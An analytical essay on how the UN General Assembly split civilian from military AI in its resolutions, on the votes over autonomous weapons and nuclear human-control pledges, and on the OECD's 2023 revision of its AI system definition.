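Since March 2024, the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members, has confined its main resolutions on civilian AI to "the non-military domain" and dealt with military uses in separate resolutions. It could have treated AI as a single subject, unlike the Geneva group, which deals only with weapons. The civilian resolutions passed without a vote, while the military ones go to a vote each year. In December 2025, Russia and the United States voted against the military resolutions.

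### The clause in the 2024 resolutions

The United States proposed the Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, number 78/265, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The preamble of the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), excludes military AI by stating that the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems "refers to artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain". The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to its catalogue, so no government formally objected.

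The resolution loosely defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, but not AI itself. The phrase comes from the title of an executive order that President Biden had signed the previous October. The resolution describes these systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, responsible, protective of privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and respectful of human rights and international law. Nobody could test for most of these aims. The resolution sets no maximum error rate, for example, and only "reliable" has much to do with safety in the engineering sense.

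Leaving AI undefined caused few problems because the duties are mild. For the most part the Assembly "encourages" governments to act in line with their own priorities, so no court has to decide whether a given program is AI. The most demanding paragraph calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. It refers to AI systems in general, while the military exclusion qualifies only "safe, secure and trustworthy" ones, so read literally it would also cover an army's surveillance software. Few governments can have intended this, and the Assembly's later texts state the exclusion more broadly.

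The resolution also lists eleven stages in the life cycle of an AI system, from "pre-design" through testing, sale and procurement to decommissioning. This covers more than the Geneva group could agree on for weapons, since a reference to design and development was cut from its 2026 report. But the exclusion can be hard to apply at the pre-design stage, when the developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether a hospital or an army will use it.

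Much of the rest of the resolution concerns capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. The Assembly resolved to close the gaps in AI between and within countries, and called for training, financing and help for developing countries to use data and computing power. It also called for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". This condition protects the technology's owners, because a company can withhold its model if it does not like the terms. The promise of help probably made it easier for poorer countries to support a resolution on safeguards for a technology they mostly import.

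China led the next resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, also without a vote. Its main subject was capacity-building. Like the American text, it did not define AI and applied only to the non-military domain. The United States and China could let each other's resolutions pass partly because neither text covered their military competition.

### How the exclusion reached the scientific panel

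In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad political agreement, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The Pact itself dealt with autonomous weapons and, as Robert in den Bosch told delegates in New York, called on the Geneva group to finish its work quickly. The annex dealt with digital technology in the non-military domain, and in it the Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance.

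Governments then had to agree on how the two bodies would work. Costa Rica and Spain led what Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, calls months of difficult negotiations. The result was resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The exclusion grew with each of the later drafts:

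- In the second revision, the UN General Assembly draft used "non-military domain" only to describe the commitments in the Global Digital Compact.
- The third revision, a UN General Assembly draft from June 2025, applied the phrase to the new resolution, which "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes.
- The fourth revision, the UN General Assembly draft of 17 July, extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. The adopted text kept this wording almost unchanged.

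The last change mattered most because, under the third revision, the panel's supporters could have argued that the exclusion applied only to the resolution itself and that the panel was free to choose its topics. Under the adopted text, the activities of both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain and do not refer to" AI for military purposes.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year. The United Nations describes the panel as the first global scientific body on AI.

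The exclusion prevents the panel from assessing autonomous weapons, software that recommends targets, AI in military planning or AI in the command of nuclear forces. The panel can probably still study how criminals might misuse a chatbot, since a criminal gang is not a military. It can also assess the general abilities of a model that an army has bought. The boundary between these cases is uncertain because the resolution defines neither "domain" nor "military purposes". For example, an army's payroll software is off limits if "domain" refers to the user, but perhaps not if "purposes" means fighting.

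The clause is in the preamble, which usually carries less weight than the numbered paragraphs, but the panel still has good reason to respect it. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. If the panel published a study of targeting software before then, any government that disliked the panel would have a reason to oppose renewal. Members can still publish such work elsewhere under their own names.

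The dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts up to two days. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026, alongside a UN technology summit, and the second for New York in 2027. The panel presents its report at the dialogue. Topics include safe AI systems, human rights, open-source software and "robust human oversight", which also took up much of the Geneva talks on weapons. Delegates to the dialogue can discuss how closely a doctor should supervise a diagnostic program, but not an officer's supervision of a targeting program.

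Even after excluding military uses, governments were unwilling to commit to much else. The July draft provided for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" on priorities for governing AI. The adopted text replaced this with "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" and did not mention a declaration. This weakened the commitment more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" in Geneva, where governments still had a document to write.

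### The resolutions on autonomous weapons

The Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee votes on each draft before the full Assembly does.

| Resolution | Vote in the full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main step |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 79/62, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
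| 80/57, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | A call on the CCW parties to complete their elements of an instrument |

The 2024 figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), which called the number of votes in favour a record. The 2025 figures come from the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

Much of the rise from 152 General Assembly votes in 2023 to 166 in 2024 probably reflects attendance rather than growing support. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that 164 states voted for the 2023 text in the First Committee, twelve more than later did in the full Assembly. In 2024 the Assembly vote was higher than the committee vote. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives a committee vote of 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and *166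 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the five extra votes in December to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. The committee total in October 2026 was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, so support in committee was almost the same as in 2023.

Opposition has changed more, rising from three votes against in 2024 to six in 2025: Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States. China, Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The governments that could do most to limit these weapons were therefore over-represented among the thirteen that did not vote in favour.

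None of the three adopted resolutions defines an autonomous weapon. The draft of the 2025 text, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), has "lethal" in its title, but its main paragraphs refer simply to "autonomous weapons systems". Delegates in New York did not have to settle the Geneva dispute over lethality because no limit on weapons depended on it.

The wording on people's role was equally cautious. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on "the role of humans in the use of force". Egypt voted in favour but wanted firmer wording, and its representative then told the First Committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Two years later the Assembly stressed the importance of the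 human role for responsibility, accountability and compliance with the law, but did not require human control or judgement. A human "role" is a weaker standard than either of these, much like "human-machine interaction" in the 2019 guiding principles.

The 2025 text goes further on a binding instrument but still does not ask for a treaty. Its preamble notes, without endorsing, the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The same paragraph also notes his remark that the CCW's work is moving in the right direction. The numbered paragraphs ask the CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations" but do not specify what the parties should negotiate. A government that preferred a political declaration could therefore vote for the text, though the United States and Russia voted against it.

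In other ways the Assembly's text is broader than any the Geneva group adopted. It affirms that human rights law and international criminal law apply to autonomous weapons, as well as international humanitarian law and the UN Charter. It also covers the risks of an arms race, of wars starting more easily and of armed groups obtaining the weapons. These subjects are hard to fit into the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Assembly held consultations in New York in 2025, which In den Bosch welcomed partly because delegates could discuss topics that the Geneva group's narrow mandate and few meeting days left out.

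The 2025 text encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" but did not provide for another round of these consultations. The Assembly sent the main work back to the CCW. This avoided a competing negotiation, but treaty supporters gave up the chance to outvote their opponents.

The effect of the Assembly's pressure on the Geneva talks is hard to establish. The First Committee approved its first text on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) reports that the CCW parties agreed on a new mandate for the expert group on 17 November. The vote may have helped, since it showed that most governments could take the subject to another forum. But the mandate was due for renewal anyway, and the new one included no commitment to negotiate.

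### Military AI beyond weapons

Armies use AI for much more than attacking targets. It can sort intelligence, plan supply routes, predict which engines will fail and recommend targets to an officer. In December 2024 the Assembly addressed these uses in a separate resolution, 79/239, on AI in the military domain and its implications for peace and security. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report focused on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, to avoid duplicating the Geneva talks.

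The Assembly again divided the subject, assigning civilian AI to the panel and the dialogue, leaving autonomous weapons mainly to talks in Geneva, and giving other military uses their own process. In 2025 it also adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command.

The Netherlands introduced a second resolution on military AI in 2025. It mainly added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to all states. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch representative said the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint and that states should define one together as their understanding evolved. The exchanges would cover the Secretary-General's report, existing and proposed norms, and possible next steps. Participants had no instruction to draft anything, unlike the Geneva weapons group.

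Even so, Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against the text in December 2025, while 167 states voted for it and five abstained. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the country changed its vote because it feared the process would lead to a global governance regime. That fear seems out of proportion to three days of discussion, although the sponsors' refusal to name an endpoint may have encouraged it.

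### One model in several processes

Suppose a government buys a general-purpose AI model to plan deliveries of medicine to hospitals. Its army then uses the same model to plan fuel convoys. Later, the army uses it to rank buildings for attack based on drone footage, with an officer making the final choice. Finally, the army connects it to armed drones and lets it choose and strike targets by itself. The software may hardly change across these uses, but each falls under a different part of the UN's work.

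| Use of the model | Scientific panel and dialogue | Military AI exchanges | Autonomous weapons talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine deliveries | Yes | No | No |
| Fuel convoys | No | Yes | No |
| Ranking buildings for an officer | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Choosing and striking targets | No | Only in passing | Yes |

Suppose also that the model tends to mistake hospitals for warehouses. The panel could report research on this error in civilian mapping, and any army could infer from the report that the model might make the same error in military use. The panel could not state that conclusion itself. It also could not assess how often officers under fire accept the model's ranking without checking it, or how the error rate changes when smoke covers a city. Those questions concern military use, and studying the model in a civilian office would not answer them.

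The exclusion removes the military uses of dual-use models from the panel's work, but not the models themselves. The panel can still cover most research on the underlying technology, but almost none on what happens when soldiers rely on it.

Excluding military AI from the panel's mandate was somewhat less of a loss because the panel only assesses existing research, and armies publish little about how well their targeting software performs. With a military mandate, the panel might have had to rely on thin evidence, and governments might have fought harder over who sat on it. But a respected scientific body that reported this lack of evidence would have put some pressure on armies to publish more.

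### Did the exclusion make consensus possible?

The voting record gives this claim some support. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution on the panel and dialogue without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's catalogue. Less than four months later, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against a military AI resolution that called for little more than talks. The civilian resolution was a larger institutional commitment, since it set up a standing panel and an annual meeting. If the panel's work had covered military uses, at least one of those governments would probably have demanded a vote.

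Besides excluding military AI, governments made two other concessions: they replaced the negotiations on a declaration with consultations, and they made the panel's reports non-prescriptive. The United States objected to the military text because it feared global governance, and that objection could apply equally to civilian AI. Removing weapons from the civilian process made it easier to accept, but the weakness of the commitments must have helped too.

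The Assembly also did not need consensus. A majority could have created a panel covering both military and civilian AI, as 164 states later adopted the autonomous weapons resolution over six objections. But the Assembly would have lost the cooperation of some governments whose companies and armies lead in AI. A panel that only synthesises published research could perhaps have managed without them, but a dialogue on AI governance that the United States refused to attend would have been much less useful.

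Critics of the exclusion have a strong point about danger. It is odd for the world's main scientific assessment of AI risk to cover a mistaken delivery plan that delays a shipment of medicine but not a mistaken target list that can lead to the destruction of a hospital. But critics go too far if they claim that the exclusion removed military AI from the only process open to every state, because the New York consultations of 2025 and the Geneva exchanges on military AI were both open to all UN members. The problem is that these meetings are short and temporary, and neither has a scientific panel to inform it.

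It would have been better to keep the civilian panel and give the military talks their own expert body. The civilian consensus would have survived, and delegates discussing the army's use of the model could have asked experts about its error rate. The Assembly could still create such a body by majority vote. Widening the existing panel's mandate at the 2027 review would be riskier, because a government that opposed the change could ask for a vote on the whole arrangement.

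## Human control in nuclear, military and leaders' declarations

On 31 October 2025 the United States joined France and the United Kingdom in promising to keep human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. Less than five months later, it refused to accept the term "human control" in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. A government can do both partly because the term has several meanings, some of which commit it to much less than others.

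### Three meanings

"Human control" can mean that a person decides on each use of force, or that people can stop a system once it is running, whether or not anyone approved what it is doing. It can also mean that people, rather than AI systems, direct how AI as a whole develops, for example by deciding whether to train a more capable model.

Suppose a government guards its coast with a missile battery that detects aircraft and fires automatically, while an officer sits beside a switch that shuts it down within a second. The officer can stop the battery, but nobody decides on each shot. After a near miss with an airliner, the government requires the officer to approve every launch. Meanwhile, the laboratory that supplies the software has let an AI system design, train and test each new version, and its staff only install the result. The government can truthfully announce that a human decides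 on every shot, although nobody is directing the development of the software that identifies targets for the officer.

### The nuclear pledges

In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*.

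China agreed to a narrower statement in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

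The two wordings would apply differently to early-warning software that combines radar and satellite data and alerts a president that missiles will land in six minutes. If the president orders retaliation, a human has made the decision, which satisfies the Lima statement even if nobody had time to check the warning. The Western pledge also covers actions that inform the decision, so a person should have been involved in assessing the warning. The pledge does not specify how much involvement would be enough.

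Both governments gave up very little in the Lima statement. *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) reports that Sullivan acknowledged neither country was about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI, and that he called human control a "straightforward proposition" to start with. Leaders have strong reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, but less reason to promise a human decision on each shot by an air defence system, which may have to fire faster than its crew can decide.

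### Why the nuclear states opposed resolution 80/23

A year after the Lima meeting, Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on the same subject. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of both the Lima statement and the British and French pledge. It "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. These systems carry warnings and orders, so the demand is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use the weapons. The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using the weapons.

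The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution on autonomous weapons received 46 more votes in favour that same month. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

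France gave the three Western nuclear powers' reasons for opposing the resolution in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). It objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then restated the three countries' commitment to human control. The objection has some basis, because the preamble mentions that AI could help to verify disarmament but not that it might make nuclear command safer, for instance by catching a false alarm. India and Japan gave similar reasons for abstaining, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). India also said that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons. Japan relies on American nuclear protection, as does Australia, which also wanted more on the opportunities but voted in favour.

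Russia's delegate argued that governments had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Russia also wanted states with nuclear weapons to lead such discussions, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. Russia is right that "human control" is unclear, as the difference between the Lima and Western wordings shows. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, also thought it neglected what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons. But Russia urged other delegations to vote against the text, when a government that only wanted a clearer term could have proposed one or abstained.

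The separate votes on paragraphs suggest that the nuclear states were less worried about the words "human control" than about other parts of the text. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists only two such votes, one on a paragraph about the technical flaws of AI and the other on putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda again the next year, which eight states opposed in the final vote. No government forced a separate vote on the demand for human control. Egypt complained that Mexico had already given up much of the text's ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

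These states can therefore accept human control when they write the wording themselves and it covers a decision they do not want to delegate. They resist when other governments extend the term to whole systems and plan to revisit the subject every year. The Geneva talks on conventional weapons raised both problems, along with proposals to limit how long and over what area a weapon could operate.

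Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to call for human control over these weapons. The 75 parties to the treaty that bans them did so at a conference in December 2026, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). No nuclear power attended.

### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

Governments have also written about human control in non-binding declarations on military AI in general. In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain, in The Hague. The United States launched its own text there, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026.

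| Text | Human role | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | Human oversight, bearing in mind people's limited time and capacity | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 version | "Appropriate care" by personnel, a responsible human chain of command, and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system | Nearly 60 states, including the United States but not China or Russia |
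| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, including measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 states present, by Reuters' count, without the United States or China |

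The Political Declaration's language on human control became weaker as it gained supporters. The February 2023 version contained the Western nuclear pledge, almost word for word, and a call for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The November version, which other states endorsed, contains neither. Its closest reference to human control is to the ability to deactivate a system, which it gives only as an example of a suitable safeguard. A state could endorse the declaration and still use the coastal battery in its automatic mode.

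The Seoul blueprint restored the nuclear pledge and went furthest on conventional force. The Biden administration endorsed the blueprint, which mentioned human control over the use of force, though only among "appropriate measures" and next to the "judgement" that American officials preferred. The refusal in Geneva in March 2026 came from the Trump administration. The change of government explains only part of the inconsistency, because the Trump administration had itself reaffirmed human control over nuclear weapons in October 2025.

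The same administration has objected to the UN as a forum as well as to the wording. In its *Explanation of vote* on the broader military AI resolution of 2025, the United States declared that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN. It still did not join the declaration of the A Coruña summit, which was held outside the UN and referred to human responsibility, a principle the United States has long supported.

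China's record is just as uneven. In Geneva it defended "human control" while trying to remove the limits on duration and area, and it endorsed the mild text in The Hague but not the stronger one in Seoul. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China's delegation promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" in A Coruña but did not join the declaration.

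### The statements of November 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 article *The AI arms race has a new front*, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

China had used almost the same phrase in October 2023 in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which deals mostly with civilian AI. The phrase does not mention weapons or any particular decision. It most naturally refers to the development of the technology, though a government could claim to comply because its systems have an off switch. The wording restated China's existing position, and it is unclear whether the United States accepted it.

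US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if both leaders did agree to it, "involved" is a weak word because it covers the hurried, nominal approval that "meaningful human control" was meant to exclude.

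The agreement Bessent described has no text, so other governments cannot quote it or build on it, and China can deny having made it. The Lima statement was also brief and non-binding, but it was written down, so the General Assembly could quote it a year later and urge other states to make similar declarations.

On 30 November, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of the development of AI. He warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

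A government could sign such a compact without changing anything about its weapons. In the coastal battery example, it would have to put people back in charge of the laboratory, but the battery could keep firing by itself. A government that kept only the promise Bessent described would have to involve an officer in the battery's decisions but could leave the laboratory unchanged.

### Which duties outsiders could check

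The Lima statement would be very hard to check. A foreign government would need to know what software contributes to a decision inside another country's nuclear command, which is among any state's most closely guarded information. It might learn of a breach only after a launch. The Western pledge has the same weakness, and its broader wording covers more actions that outsiders cannot observe.

In resolution 80/23, the Assembly asked nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies on human control and explain how they put them into practice. Anybody can check whether a state has published a policy, and a one-sentence pledge would not explain how it is applied. But the paragraph only "urges" these states to act, and none of them voted for it. A published policy would not prove that officers follow it, though it would let other governments ask about specifics, such as whether two people must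 confirm a warning before it reaches the president.

States that endorse the Political Declaration similarly undertake to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" on how they implement it. Outsiders can see whether a defence ministry has published anything, but the ministry decides what information is appropriate. The summit texts mostly encourage governments to adopt national strategies and share information. The A Coruña declaration qualifies the sharing of information on national oversight with "where consistent with national security".

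Neither account of the Shenzhen talks contains a duty that anyone could check. China's phrase does not specify what a government must do, and Bessent's version has no agreed text to compare with a government's conduct. The Manchester Compact could contain such a duty, because Burnham's plan includes disclosure and independent checks. If developers had to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days to a body with the right to inspect their records, other governments could find out who had broken the rule. A rule on human oversight would need similar detail, such as requiring a named person to approve each training run in which an AI system designs its successor. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain may enter the negotiations without such a domestic rule to offer as a model.

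## The OECD's definition of an AI system

The OECD defines "AI system" in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which ministers adopted in May 2019. The Recommendation also sets out five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for governments. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work in four meetings. According to *What is AI?*, an OECD article explaining the definition, the drafters defined "AI system" instead of "AI" because a system is more tangible and easier for policymakers to work with. The OECD had already revised the definition once by March 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted the first of its resolutions on civilian AI, none of which defines the technology.

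### What changed in November 2023

| Element | 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | "make" the outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" them |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
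| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| How systems differ | "varying levels of autonomy" | "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The 2019 wording assumed that people set a system's objectives. That suits a chess program whose developer tells it to win, but it fits a chatbot less well. The OECD explained that ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Its developers may not know exactly which objectives it has acquired. The OECD's other example was a self-driving car that follows traffic rules without an explicit goal of protecting lives. Under the old wording, a company might have argued that its chatbot was not an AI system because it had no human-defined objectives. The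 main effect of the change was to rule out this argument, which would have been weak anyway because people choose how to train the model.

"Infers" was the most important addition. In 2019 a machine qualified as an AI system if it could make a prediction, recommendation or decision, however it arrived at the result. Since 2023 it has also had to infer how to generate its output. The OECD first explained this as passing input through one or more models to compute an output. An image recognition program, for example, passes the pixels of a photograph through a neural network and names the object it shows. Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new data. In later guidance, the OECD added that "infer how to generate outputs" also covers the build phase, when developers or their software derive the model from data or other input.

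The OECD added "content" in response to chatbots and image generators. According to the OECD, content is technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so the 2019 definition already covered these systems. The addition prevents anyone from arguing that a poem is none of the three. The phrase "such as" may matter more in the long run, because it opens a list of outputs that was closed in 2019. A system that issues commands to other software now qualifies even if it is unclear which kind of output a command is.

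Replacing "real" with "physical" probably did not change which systems the definition covered. The old contrast between "real" and "virtual" implied that virtual environments were not real, although software acts in them and receives real signals back. The new word also matched the wording in other international processes. The revision also changed "influencing" to "can influence", which covers a system that has not yet affected anything, much as "is capable of" does in the Geneva group's description of weapons.

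The last change added adaptiveness to autonomy. The OECD defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a task to it. Adaptiveness means that a system can keep changing after its release, as when speech recognition software adjusts to its owner's voice. An AI system doesn't need either, because the OECD wrote only that systems vary in both. A model that never changes after release and acts only when somebody presses a key can still qualify. In the weapons talks, by contrast, autonomy brought a weapon within the definition.

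Adaptiveness matters to regulators because it can make test results out of date. Suppose an inspector finds that a recruitment program treats men and women alike. If the program keeps learning from the company's hiring decisions, that may no longer be true within months. The OECD points out that the inspector would need assurances about every future version under all possible future data, which is much harder than testing a program that stays the same. Automated tests at each update would help, but only with the faults they were designed to detect.

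### Who wanted the revision

In 2019 the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, asked for a report on the Recommendation within five years. While working on that report, governments decided that updating the definition was urgent and should come first. The OECD said it wanted the definition to be technically accurate, especially about generative AI, and aligned with rules that other bodies were drafting, including in the European Union and Japan. It attributes the initiative to its member countries collectively, so its account does not show which government first proposed the update.

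The EU's timetable best explains the hurry. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, a binding law, and much of the lobbying over the Act's definition of AI favoured the OECD's. The U.S. government's unofficial position paper, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), asked the EU to leave out "hand-crafted rules-based systems" and to use a definition in the spirit of the OECD's but more specific. American officials sent the paper to the European Commission and to officials in some EU capitals, according to Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*. A month later, AmCham EU, which lobbies for American companies, also called for alignment with the OECD in its *AI Act updated position* (2022). Several political groups in the European Parliament wanted the same, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act MEPs fine-tune their position ahead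 of a vote*.

At least some of the OECD's new wording was circulating in Brussels before the OECD approved it, so the European Parliament did not simply copy a finished technical standard. Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* quotes a draft of 3 March 2023 that already contained "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", both of which the OECD adopted eight months later. The draft did not include "infers", "content" or "adaptiveness". The OECD may have taken the two phrases from the Parliament, or both bodies may have drawn on a common source. Of the OECD's 38 members, 22 also belong to the EU, and the EU itself takes part in the OECD's work.

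The OECD's Digital Policy Committee and its working party on AI approved the revised definition on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The Digital Watch article *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to use the new wording in its law. EU negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act a month later. If the OECD had waited until it finished its full review in spring 2024, the EU would probably have settled its own definition first. The OECD would then have had to follow the EU's wording or accept that its largest bloc of members used a different definition.

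### Why the detail went into a memorandum

The OECD kept the definition short and put the technical explanation into a separate memorandum. It said it did this because applying the definition depends on complex technical considerations. The Digital Policy Committee approved the memorandum on 15 December 2023, five weeks after the Council adopted the definition, and the OECD (2024) published it on 5 March 2024.

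Keeping the definition separate from the memorandum also makes the explanation easier to update as the technology changes. A change to the definition needs the Council's approval, but the committee could approve the memorandum on its own. The separation also let governments agree on one sentence in time for the EU's negotiations without first settling every hard case. However, the legislators who copied that sentence did not have the finished explanation when they made their main choices.

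The OECD's explanation makes clear that a system can be AI without learning anything. The OECD includes "symbolic" systems, in which people supply the knowledge and the program reasons with it. Its example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, which let it make legal moves, but its good moves came mostly from reasoning about how a game might continue.

The minimum amount of reasoning a system must do to count as AI remains unsettled. The OECD acknowledges that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum. It also notes that popular ideas of AI change. Software that reads printed text was once considered AI, but most people no longer think of it that way, even though it still uses textbook AI methods.

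The OECD's definition of an AI system has not changed since November 2023. The Council revised the Recommendation again on 3 May 2024, adding text on misinformation and on overriding or shutting down systems that risk causing undue harm, and rewording the definition of an AI system's life cycle. The edition the OECD published in 2026 still contains the November 2023 definition of an AI system. The next report on the Recommendation is due by May 2029.

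The main test of the wording since then has been AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue goals with some independence. The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compared existing definitions of agents with the elements of the 2023 definition but did not propose a new definition. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources the paper reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data or input, and inference was often only implicit. People who define agents therefore give less attention to the features that the OECD made central in 2023. Agents that run on language models still fall within the OECD's definition, because they infer their outputs even if a definition of agents does not mention inference.

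The working paper also gives "autonomy" more content than the definition does. PPC Land lists its four levels:

- the system recommends and a person decides whether to act;
- the system acts only if a person approves;
- the system acts unless a person stops it;
- the system acts with no human involvement.

All four levels fit within the definition. A legislator could impose stricter duties on the last two, but a working paper does not commit any government to do so.

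### A broad definition in a text that binds nobody

Under the OECD's non-binding Recommendation, for example, people harmed by an AI system should receive enough information to challenge its output. Many of the Recommendation's principles allow for context and for what is technically possible.

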